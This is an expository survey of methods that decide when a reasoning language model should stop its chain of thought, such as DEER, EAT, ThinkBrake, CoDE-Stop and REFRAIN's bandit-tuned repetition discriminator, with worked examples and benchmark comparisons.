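# When Should a Reasoning Model Stop Thinking? Discriminators, Bandit Controllers and Their Rivals

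## Why a reasoning model needs a rule for when to stop

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are the best-known early examples. The working can greatly improve accuracy. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science questions, and it averaged 82% correct with its full working and 38% with none. But whoever runs the model pays for every word, and a good part of the working often comes after the model could already have answered correctly. Early stopping means cutting the working short at that point, and the hard part is recognising it while the model is still writing.

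### How a program cuts a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, then a special token called the end-of-thinking marker, then the answer. Researchers usually split the trace into reasoning steps at its blank lines, so a step is roughly a paragraph. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often signal a step in which the model goes back over earlier work (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Don't Overthink It*).

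The model generates the marker like any other token, according to its next-token probabilities. Letting the model end its trace this way is full reasoning, the reference for both accuracy and compute. A program running alongside can also insert the marker. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the program can copy the unfinished trace, add the marker to the end of the copy and let the model continue from there. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, feed the model the question, the first *n* tokens of its trace, the marker and the words "Final answer:". They keep the output up to the first line break, or up to 48 tokens, as a trial answer. Because the program works on a copy, it can discard the trial answer and let the original trace resume at the next token.

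The cue and the 48-token limit matter more than they seem to, because the marker alone does not reliably end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker partway through traces and counted how often the model later produced a second one, a sign that it had kept reasoning inside what should have been the answer. With one stopping method, this happened on about 34% of questions for QwQ-32B, 16% for a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for Qwen3-14B. When they compared ways of ending a trace, it never happened if the model had closed the trace itself. On the hardest mathematics set, when the distilled model kept reasoning, it produced a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker, which can cancel much of the saving. Artificially raising the model's attention to the inserted marker made this rarer, so part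 of the cause seems to be that the model gives the marker too little weight.

Forcing a bare answer avoids the relapse but can lower accuracy, because some models do part of their reasoning in the answer itself. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 79% when Dong and colleagues let it write its normal response after the full trace and 66% when they made it answer at once. For the Qwen3 models the gap was two points or less on three of the benchmarks, so a trial answer from those models is a reasonable approximation of the real one.

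### One question, cut in several places

Dong and colleagues recorded an example of this. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? (The ratio has 18 parts of 9 years each, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109.) Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a trace of 1,060 tokens. Its trial answers were 99 after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024.

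Cutting a model's reasoning short uses the tokens generated up to that point, plus four or five for each trial answer. A program needs only one trial answer if the cutoff is set in advance, but one at every checkpoint if it tracks how the answers change.

| Trace cut after | Answer returned | Tokens with one trial answer | Tokens with a trial answer at every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 112 (wrong) | about 260 | about 270 |
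| 512 tokens | 109 | 517 | about 535 |
| 768 tokens | 109 | about 773 | 796 |
| 1,060 tokens (full reasoning) | 109 | 1,065 | – |

Stopping at 512 tokens uses half as many tokens as full reasoning and returns the same answer. Stopping at 768 saves a quarter of the tokens. Stopping at 256 saves three quarters but gets the question wrong. Dong and colleagues call this a loss, because full reasoning would have answered correctly.

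These token counts assume a server that keeps the trace in memory and can branch from it without processing it again. If the program instead uses an outside interface that keeps nothing, it must re-send the question and the trace for every trial answer and again each time the reasoning resumes. If a re-sent token counts as a quarter of a generated one, the weight Dong and colleagues use for that case, the 796 tokens in the last column become more than 1,600. Watching the answers and stopping at 768 then uses more weighted tokens than letting the model finish.

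The first trial answer, 99, was Allen's age today, because the model solved the ratio but didn't add the ten years. It gave 99 again at 128 tokens. A program that treated two matching answers as a sign that the model had settled would have stopped there with the wrong answer.

### Overthinking

In the age problem the last 548 tokens changed nothing. This is usually called overthinking, which Yue and colleagues define as a tendency to write needlessly long, redundant or complicated reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it in a way that is easier to measure, as thought tokens that bring little or no gain in performance.

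*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early paper on the subject, counted how many times a model solved the same problem within one response. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 mostly produced two to four solutions, with more on the easier test sets. One response contained 13. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, located the step where the correct answer first appeared in traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found needless steps after it in more than half of the samples. The stronger or more heavily trained models they tried were not substantially better, so improving the model may not be enough to fix this.

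Overthinking wastes tokens and can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues took points where stopping a reasoning trace had given a correct answer and checked attempts made later in the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the later attempts failed less than 4% of the time on three mathematics sets and 13% of the time on graduate-level science questions. The highest rate they found was 21%, for an eight-billion-parameter model on a test of factual accuracy. Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the models sample their answers. To estimate how many do not, Nguyen and colleagues cut traces at random places, drew eight answers at each, and compared the reversals with what chance would produce if more reasoning never hurt. The excess averaged 1.2 percentage points. The harm is therefore real but small on average, and the case for stopping early rests mostly on saving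 tokens.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that the same kind of model also often "underthinks" on hard mathematics problems. It abandons a promising line of reasoning too soon and switches to another, and it switches more often in responses that turn out wrong. Such a trace can be very long and still contain too little sustained work on any one line. A stopping rule can save tokens in these cases, but it can't return a correct answer that the model hasn't reached.

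Nguyen and colleagues calculated the effect of a stopper with perfect hindsight, which picks, for each question, the shortest of twelve token limits that led to a correct answer. On mathematics and science, it would raise gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82% to 89% with fewer tokens. This somewhat overstates the possible gain, because twelve tries at a multiple-choice question will sometimes produce the right letter by luck, and no real rule can check the answer key between tries. None of the ten methods they tested came close to the hindsight stopper while also keeping its accuracy.

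### Stopping as a control problem

All of this fits a standard form. At each step a controller faces a state, which is the question plus the trace so far and any trial answers it has collected. It has two actions, stop or continue. And there is a payoff, which Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, write for a stop after a given step as

$$r = A - \lambda L$$

where $A$ is 1 if the resulting answer is correct and 0 if not, $L$ is the number of tokens the model has generated, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token measured in correct answers. They trained stopping policies with prices between 0.0002 and zero. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, a correct answer is worth 10,000 tokens, and another 100 tokens of reasoning are worth buying only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point.

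For the age problem at that price, the formula gives −0.026 for stopping at 256 tokens, because the answer is wrong and the token charge still applies. Stopping at 512 scores 0.949, stopping at 768 scores 0.923, and full reasoning scores 0.894. Among the recorded checkpoints, 512 is the best choice at any price above zero and below about 0.002. Above that, even a correct answer at 512 tokens scores below zero, so the best policy is to skip the reasoning and accept the wrong answer, 99.

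This arithmetic uses the answer key and the whole sequence of trial answers, and a live controller has neither. At 128 tokens, the answer 99 has appeared twice. The controller needs to compare the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that a later one will be, minus a penalty for the extra tokens. The Bellman equation expresses this comparison recursively, from one step to the next. Every practical method replaces the unknown chances with something it can compute. For instance, *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on to the model that predicts how much reward further thinking tokens will bring, and controls the length through a threshold on the penalty per token.

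Nguyen and colleagues describe the resulting loop in terms general enough to cover most of the field. The program chooses when to check the trace, and at each check it computes a stopping signal, a number meant to show whether more reasoning is needed. The signal may come from the model's internal activations, its token probabilities, or trial answers. If the signal passes a stopping threshold, the program inserts the marker and collects the answer; otherwise the trace continues.

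The problem of when to stop is much older than language models. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) considers a statistician who collects observations one at a time and, after each, either accepts one of two hypotheses or takes another observation. Wald's test tracks how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when that ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. A similar question arises with anytime algorithms, which are planning or scheduling programs that always hold a usable solution and improve it as they run. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses dynamic programming to decide when such a program should stop deliberating and act, and when it should pause to check its progress,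 since checking takes time. Neither theory applies fully to reasoning models. Wald's result requires the probability of each observation under both hypotheses, and nobody has that for a paragraph of a model's reasoning. A scheduler can often measure how good its current schedule is, but a service answering a user's question cannot grade its own trial answer.

### Two decisions, made at different speeds

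Papers on early stopping tend to conflate two decisions made on different timescales. The first is whether to stop reasoning on the current question, given the trace so far. The second is which stopping threshold to use across many questions.

One very simple signal is the number of identical trial answers in a row. On the age problem, a threshold of two stops the program at 128 tokens and returns 99. A threshold of three stops it at 1,024 tokens and returns 109, after using about 1,057 tokens in total, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. No threshold on this signal stops at 512 or 768 tokens. So the signal determines the possible stopping points, and the threshold only selects among them. The better threshold depends on the other questions in the stream. If most of them are easy and the first answer is usually right, a threshold of two will do very well even though it gets this one wrong.

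A discriminator is a rule that judges, at each reasoning step within a question, whether the model should stop reasoning. One way to choose the threshold across questions is a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. Each option is called an arm, as on a slot machine, and pulling it gives a reward that varies from one pull to the next. The only way to learn about an arm is to pull it, so the bandit uses some pulls to explore arms that look worse, in case they are better, and the rest on the arm with the best record. Regret is the total reward lost compared with pulling the best arm from the start. There are many rules for balancing exploration against using the best-known arm. The upper confidence bound, for example, gives a bonus to arms that have been tried few times.

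For early stopping, the arms are candidate thresholds. When a question arrives, the bandit picks a threshold, the discriminator runs with it until the trace ends or the program cuts it, and the bandit records a reward. Suppose one threshold earns 0.80 on average and another 0.75, and the bandit spends 200 questions on the weaker one before it settles. The regret is 200 × 0.05, equivalent to 10 correct answers. That loss is small if the stream has 100,000 questions but fairly large if it has 500. Small differences also take many questions to detect. If rewards are simply right or wrong, telling 0.80 from 0.75 with reasonable confidence takes about a thousand questions on each arm.

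This setup has two limits. First, the bandit sets the threshold before the trace begins and receives only the reward afterwards, so it cannot compensate for a discriminator whose signal fails to separate finished reasoning from unfinished. Second, live queries have no reference answers, so unless someone grades the responses, the reward has to be a proxy for correctness, such as the model's own confidence. The bandit will then optimize the threshold for that proxy rather than for correctness.

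### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has a different meaning at each level. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers to which the model assigns a 90% probability should be correct. A threshold is calibrated when someone has set it, using questions with known answers (a calibration set), so that the system meets a stated target. Dong and colleagues calibrate in this second sense. Their target is a ceiling on the lost-correct risk, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early. They use a statistical test to certify each candidate threshold against that ceiling.

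Statistical calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good stopping rule. A model that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 97% whenever it is wrong, and is right half the time, is badly calibrated. Yet a threshold of 98% would sort its answers perfectly, and a calibration set would quickly reveal that threshold. With perfectly calibrated confidence, an operator who knows that the current answer has a 90% chance of being right still doesn't know whether 500 more tokens would raise that to 91% or to 99%, or how many lost questions the service can tolerate.

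### Four positions on the threshold

DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at words like "wait" and stops when the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. Methods of this kind use one threshold, fixed in advance, for every question. Dong and colleagues have the operator collect labelled questions from the workload and deploy a threshold only if it passes a test on them, which gives a guarantee for questions of that kind. Ehab and colleagues argue that a fixed cut-off on confidence is the wrong kind of rule. They train a policy to decide when to stop, directly on a payoff that includes a penalty per token chosen by the operator. REFRAIN, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, combines a discriminator for redundant self-checking with a bandit that keeps adjusting the threshold as questions come in.

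## Stopping when the model is confident or its answer has settled

DEER takes the simplest of the four approaches. It chooses a measure that shows when the model has reached its answer, sets one threshold for it, and stops every trace that reaches that threshold. Trace length still varies with the question, because an easy one can reach the threshold after a few paragraphs and a hard one after fifty. The operator doesn't have to collect labelled questions, train anything or grade live answers. Nor does the operator have to send part of the traffic to worse thresholds, as a bandit must in order to learn.

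The way a model's uncertainty changes during a trace also supports the position. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. In the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, entropy stayed high while the trial answers kept changing, then fell abruptly to a low level, after which the answer hardly changed. If most traces look like this, any threshold between the high and low levels would stop the trace at about the same place, so a bandit would have little to tune.

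### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, built DEER around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". When the model writes one of them, the program swaps it for a prompt that asks for the final answer, and the model produces a trial answer of $n$ tokens. At each of these tokens the program takes the highest probability that the model gives to any token in its vocabulary $V$, and averages:

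$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in V} p_i(a)$$

The program ends the trace if $C$ exceeds the threshold. In longer answers, averaging can hide one uncertain token. If nine tokens have probability 0.99 and the tenth has 0.60, the average is 0.95, although the tenth may be the digit that decides whether the answer is right.

Before building DEER, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could stop reasoning early and still answer correctly. They ran a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), cut each reasoning trace at several proportions of its length, and made the model answer at each cut. At least one cut gave a correct answer for about 75% of the problems, and a cut in the first half did for 37%.

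They then ran DEER on four distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tests were MATH-500, AIME 2024, the 40 problems of another school competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On average, responses were 30% to 43% shorter and accuracy was 1.7 to 5.7 points higher. The accuracy gain is less solid than the reduction in length. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it comes entirely from AIME, where the model solved two more problems out of 30, and from GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 59.1%. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that overthinking lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on average, so a ten-point rise looks too large to come from preventing overthinking alone.

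HALT-CoT, which Laaouach proposed in 2025, uses the whole distribution over answers and not only the top choice. Its signal is the entropy

$$H_k = -\sum_a p_k(a)\log p_k(a)$$

where $p_k(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after step $k$, and the program stops when $H_k$ falls below a threshold. Two answers at even odds give 0.69, a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.20, and certainty gives zero. On GSM8K this saved 15% to 30% of the tokens and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points of full reasoning, according to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

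*Think Just Enough* (2025) argues that HALT-CoT needs a new threshold for each dataset. It may also need one for each model, judging by a rerun in *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced REFRAIN. With Qwen3-8B, HALT-CoT saved no tokens on GSM8K and 11% on MATH-500, and it used slightly more tokens than full reasoning on two other datasets. With gpt-oss-20b, it saved 25% to 46% on the same four datasets but lost almost six points of accuracy on one of them, a set of commonsense questions.

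### Signals at the end-of-thinking marker

Each trial answer uses tokens, and some signals need many trial answers. Think-or-Not, another entropy rule, has the model draft several candidate answers at every sentence. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen3-4B and found that it shortened the traces by a fifth but raised total token use by 40%.

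Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do without the trial answer. EAT is short for entropy after the end-of-thinking marker. After each paragraph the program adds the marker to a copy of the trace and computes the entropy of the model's distribution over the single token that would come next. Call this $E_n$ after paragraph $n$. The program keeps a running average $M$ and a running variance $V$:

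$$M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1} + \alpha E_n, \qquad V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1} + \alpha (E_n - M_n)^2$$

The constant $\alpha$, about 0.2, sets how quickly older paragraphs lose influence. The program ends the reasoning when $V$, corrected for starting at zero, drops below a threshold $\delta$. The rule therefore stops a trace once its entropy is steady, whether low or high. It can also end a trace in which the model remains stuck between several answers, which DEER would let continue.

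On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule saved 12% to 22% of the tokens without losing accuracy, and each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. A different model can compute the entropy by processing the reasoning model's text. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama this way, and a four-billion-parameter model to stop Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule can therefore be used when a provider shows the reasoning but not the probabilities.

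The threshold $\delta$ matters a good deal, even though entropy falls abruptly. On 20 AIME problems, Hosseini and colleagues got 20% right with $\delta = 0.1$, 55% with 0.001 and 70% with 0.00001, while average token use rose from about 2,000 to 9,400 and then 10,400. The variance estimate also reacts slowly. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it loses at most about a fifth of its value per paragraph, so each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ requires at least ten more paragraphs of stable entropy.

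The model's own inclination to stop is a signal as well, since the end-of-thinking marker may be a likely next token long before the model actually writes it. In ThinkBrake, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare the marker's probability, at the end of each sentence, with the probability of the likeliest other token $y^*$. They stop the trace when

$$\log\frac{p(y^*)}{p(\text{marker})} \le \tau$$

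With $\tau = 0.1$, the value used for most models, the marker has to be at least 90% as likely as the best continuation. If the best continuation is "Wait", with a probability of 30%, the marker needs a probability of at least 27%.

Song and colleagues also tried a plain difference of probabilities, without the logarithm, but it cut reasoning far too short, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 64% to 47%. The plain difference fails when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the best continuation has a probability of 3% and the marker 0.1%, the difference is small enough to trigger a stop, even though the continuation is thirty times as likely. Song and colleagues also prove that, when the model always takes its most likely token, using ThinkBrake with a fixed threshold is the same as adding a constant bonus to the marker's score at every sentence end.

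They chose $\tau$ on a sample of mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and applied it unchanged to three other Qwen3 models, to science questions and to tool use. Over six mathematics and science benchmarks, the savings for the six models ranged from 8% to 30%. Five of the models scored between 1.7 points below and 0.3 points above full reasoning. The sixth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking itself, lost four points on average and ten to thirteen on the two AIME sets. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning needed $\tau = 2.5$, which lets the program stop when the marker is only 8% as likely as the best continuation. The value therefore carried over fairly well between kinds of question, but not to every model.

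### Answers that stop changing

Answer convergence needs no probabilities at all. The program collects trial answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and stops when the last $m$ of them agree:

$$a_k = a_{k-1} = \dots = a_{k-m+1}$$

Liu and Wang proposed this in 2025 and found, as Dong and colleagues report, that on mathematics benchmarks the trial answer typically stops changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps, so stopping there could save up to 40% of them. But while the model is still reasoning, a program cannot tell whether a run of identical answers will continue. Early in a trace, a guess may repeat because the model has not yet done any work that would change it. In the age problem, the first two answers matched and were both wrong.

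Hosseini and colleagues ran three of these rules on the same recorded traces, along with their own rule, CoDE-Stop, which also uses how confidence changes over time. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per question, including those in trial answers. Each entry is an average over AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond.

| Rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | Nemotron 8B |
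|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4%, 8,344 | 83.3%, 7,532 | 66.0%, 7,514 | 73.2%, 5,729 |
| DEER | 77.4%, 6,294 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 72.0%, 4,830 |
| EAT | 73.6%, 6,777 | 78.5%, 6,293 | 62.5%, 6,824 | 70.5%, 5,417 |
| Answer convergence | 51.1%, 3,191 | 61.9%, 3,419 | 51.0%, 4,170 | 53.7%, 2,399 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9%, 5,960 | 78.1%, 4,287 | 63.3%, 5,848 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

No rule here beats full reasoning on accuracy. DEER still does well, using 16% to 38% fewer tokens and losing one to four points. Sun and colleagues got much worse results with it on Qwen3-8B, where it scored 51% on MATH-500. EAT does worse than its designers' own results suggest, though a competing team chose its settings on 20 problems. Answer convergence loses 15 to 27 points, and even on school arithmetic it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 95% to 75%.

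Requiring the answer to stay the same for longer helps on easy questions. Dynasor stops when the answer has not changed over a window of steps. When Song and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it matched full reasoning on GSM8K with 34% fewer tokens, but it scored eight points lower on MATH-500 and fourteen points lower on AIME 2024.

### Does a confident answer mean finished reasoning?

In one test, an entropy rule did worse than stopping at random. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, Sun and colleagues averaged the entropy of the tokens in each reasoning step and, from the tenth step on, stopped the trace when the average fell below 0.1. Accuracy was 63.4%, against 91.4% for full reasoning. A rule that ignored the text and stopped at random, with a probability that grew with the number of steps, got 68.6% right with slightly fewer tokens. The entropy rule presumably did worse because routine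 algebra in the middle of a solution is as predictable as the closing lines.

This result is not good evidence against DEER or HALT-CoT, since neither rule uses the entropy of the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues had already found that this entropy is much noisier than the entropy after the marker and has no clear relation to accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' own comparison, HALT-CoT, which uses the entropy of the answer, scored 91.8% on the same problems but saved little.

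The confidence of the reasoning tokens has a similar defect. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) aligned 3,200 traces at the point where the model's final answer first appears and averaged them. Confidence jumps sharply there, both overall and within each of their mathematics, coding and science sources. But the jump is hard to make out in a single trace, which is all a program has while the model is running.

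Signals taken from the trial answer are harder to dismiss. To justify stopping, such a signal has to show that further reasoning wouldn't improve the answer, even if the answer is wrong. If the model is confident in a wrong answer and would still give it after another 5,000 tokens, stopping doesn't reduce accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test across academic subjects, Dong and colleagues' four models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong with full reasoning, so this is a common case. Stopping on a confident wrong answer reduces accuracy only when further reasoning would have corrected it.

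Dong and colleagues tested four signals: the confidence of the trial answer, its entropy, the length of the current run of identical answers, and a sudden jump in confidence. They required the lost-correct risk to stay under 5%. Certified together under that limit, the four signals saved less than 20% of the tokens in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The trial answers added only 1% to 7% to the reasoning tokens, so they were not the reason the savings were small.

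Suppose a confidence threshold stops the model early on 600 of 1,000 questions, and 540 of those answers are right. If full reasoning would have corrected 55 of the other 60, the rule loses 5.5% of all questions, which is too many. The operator then has to raise the threshold, and because confidence doesn't separate the 55 from the 540, most of the 540 run longer too.

Hosseini and colleagues tracked confidence in the trial answer over the course of a trace, using Qwen3-4B on AIME. Confidence rose quickly when the model was heading for a correct answer, and tended to rise more slowly and less steadily when it was heading for a wrong one. The two groups were well separated early in the trace but overlapped later. Wrong traces were also longer, at more than 25,000 tokens against 12,000 for correct ones. A fixed confidence threshold therefore separates right from wrong answers worst in the long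 traces, which use most of the tokens.

Agreement between answers has a problem of its own. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used the fact that Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so that the same weights serve as their own control. For each problem Althoubi drew eight answers, kept the $n$ wrong ones, and computed the chance that two of them coincide:

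$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the wrong answer $a$ appeared. If a model answers 12 three times and 15 once, and both are wrong, $C$ is 6/12, or one half. The average $C$ rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the eight-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

The models are more accurate with reasoning on, so their remaining errors come from harder problems, and that alone might explain the rise. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the rise appeared in all nine cases. A reasoning model that makes an error tends to repeat it, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Trial answers from a single trace share all the text before the cut, so they are probably even less independent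 than Althoubi's separate samples.

Reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so there are fewer questions on which agreement can mislead.

Althoubi also found that in the eight-billion-parameter model, a higher average log-probability of the answer tokens, a measure similar to DEER's confidence, predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. This finding concerns finished answers to different questions, and a stopping rule might only need confidence to rise within a single trace. But DEER applies the same threshold to every question, so 0.95 has to mean roughly the same thing on all of them.

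Perhaps the information is in the network's internal activations but doesn't reach the output. Dong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on one layer of Qwen3-8B to predict, at each checkpoint, whether stopping there was safe. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen safe point above a randomly chosen unsafe one, was 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Other layers did no better. At the 5% ceiling, this classifier saved 14% of the tokens on MATH-500 and 19% on MMLU-Pro.

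That result comes from one linear classifier on one model, so the activations may hold more information than it detected. TERMINATOR reads them with a full extra layer trained on tens of thousands of traces, and it shortened traces by 14% to 55% on four benchmarks. Its task is easier in one respect, because it only has to detect that the model's final answer has appeared, whether or not that answer is correct.

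### Using the history of confidence

Some methods therefore require more evidence before stopping. PUMA stops only when the trial answer is stable and confident and a trained detector classifies the reasoning as redundant. CoDE-Stop relies on confidence alone but also uses its history. At each "Wait", it prompts for a trial answer and computes a confidence $c_i$ much as DEER does. It stops when $c_i$ reaches a threshold, which rises to 0.95 by the second check and stays there. This part of the method is nearly identical to DEER.

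The new part is a second way to stop, meant for traces that are going nowhere:

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\left(1+\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right), \qquad v_i = 1 \text{ if } 2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens written by check $i$, and $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ is what confidence would be at the next check if it changed by the same amount again. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5 and counts as a bad step, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7 and does not. Bad steps gain weight as the trace grows, so one at token 1,000 counts as 1 when it happens and 3.3 by token 10,000. This emphasizes the early part of the trace, where right and wrong traces differed most. When $D_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the program ends the trace and takes whatever answer the model gives.

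On all four models, CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens than DEER and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate. That is closer to a further step along the same trade-off than to the better trade-off Hosseini and colleagues describe. Under the payoff formula, CoDE-Stop beats DEER on Qwen3-14B only if a correct answer is worth less than about 26,000 tokens, and on Qwen3-4B only if it is worth less than about 67,000. At 10,000 tokens, the value used in the age example, it beats DEER on all four models. Above roughly 80,000, full reasoning beats both rules on three of the four.

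The score does identify traces that are going badly. The 50 AIME traces with the highest scores were longer, more repetitive and much less often correct than the 50 with the lowest, and their trial answers changed far more often. Hosseini and colleagues print one of the high-scoring traces. The problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and then for the sum of its thousands digit and the remaining three-digit number. The model ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens and wrote out the candidate 5694 more than 200 times, each time considering whether a higher one existed. The correct number is 5694 (1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7). Cutting this trace early would have been sensible because the model had already found the number and kept doubting it. A rule that requires high confidence before stopping may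 let such a trace run for a very long time.

$D_k$ depends heavily on the length of the trace. If a constant fraction $p$ of the steps are bad and the steps are about equally long, $D_k$ grows as $2pk$, in proportion to the number of steps. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to remove the effect of length, nearly all the extra saving disappeared. Adding a limit of 40 steps to DEER also recovered part of the gain on wrong traces, though CoDE-Stop shortened those traces further at the same accuracy.

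The rule was meant to use one threshold everywhere, but because the score grows with length, $\tau$ has to be set for each workload. For the distilled Llama model it is 7.6 on GSM8K and 90.7 on AIME. Hosseini and colleagues tune it once, on 40 competition problems, and then multiply it by the ratio of the new benchmark's average trace length, in steps, to the old one's. Accuracy stayed within two points of what a separately tuned $\tau$ gave on each benchmark. This scaling needs no answer key, but the model first has to finish its reasoning on a sample of the new questions.

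## Detecting repeated self-checking: the two-stage discriminator

Most of the rules so far depend on the model's probabilities or its trial answers, but the discriminator in REFRAIN uses the text of the trace. It ends the reasoning when the model has proposed an answer and then writes a self-checking paragraph that closely resembles an earlier one.

There is good evidence that much of this self-checking changes nothing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to mark every candidate answer in 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models. When a model kept going after a candidate answer, the next candidate was a confirmation more than 90% of the time. It replaced a wrong answer with a right one in less than 2% of cases for most models. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added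 only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. A rule that always stopped at the first candidate would lose those points, so a discriminator has to separate the checks that change nothing from the few that correct an answer.

The word "wait" can introduce either a new consideration or a repeated check. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the jump in the answer's probability. Before the jump, the word usually introduces a new consideration, while after it the model is usually double-checking or restating a solution it already has. REFRAIN is meant to react only to the second kind, which it has to recognise from the text.

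### The stop rule

The program tests each step of the trace as the model finishes it. The first stage looks for reflection phrases, which Sun and colleagues collected from earlier studies and grouped into four families:

- self-check, such as "wait", "let me check" and "hold on"
- strategy shift, such as "alternatively" and "let me try"
- uncertainty, such as "not sure" and "hmm"
- retrospective, such as "earlier we saw" and "from before"

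A step counts as reflective if it contains at least one phrase from any family. But the program ignores reflective steps until an earlier step has contained a provisional answer cue, such as "the answer is" or "the answer should be". Otherwise a "wait" in the opening lines could end the trace before the model had any answer.

The second stage measures repetition. A sentence encoder, a small neural network, turns each step into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts have little in common. The program compares the new step with every earlier one and keeps the highest similarity:

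$$\phi_n=\max_{1\le j<n}\cos(e_n,e_j)$$

Here $e_n$ is the vector for step $n$. The program stops the trace at the first step for which

$$h_{n-1}=1,\qquad r_n=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_n\ge\tau$$

where $h_{n-1}$ is 1 if an answer cue has appeared before step $n$, $r_n$ is 1 if step $n$ contains a reflection phrase, and $\tau$ is the stopping threshold. It then makes the model answer at once.

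A lower threshold $\tau$ stops a given trace at the same step or sooner, because every step similar enough to count as repetition at a higher threshold also counts at a lower one. For example, a step with a similarity of 0.7 ends the trace at $\tau=0.65$ but not at $\tau=0.75$. The preprint by Sun and colleagues stated this relationship backwards, and the published version corrects it. REFRAIN's bandit picks $\tau$ for each question from five values between 0.60 and 0.80.

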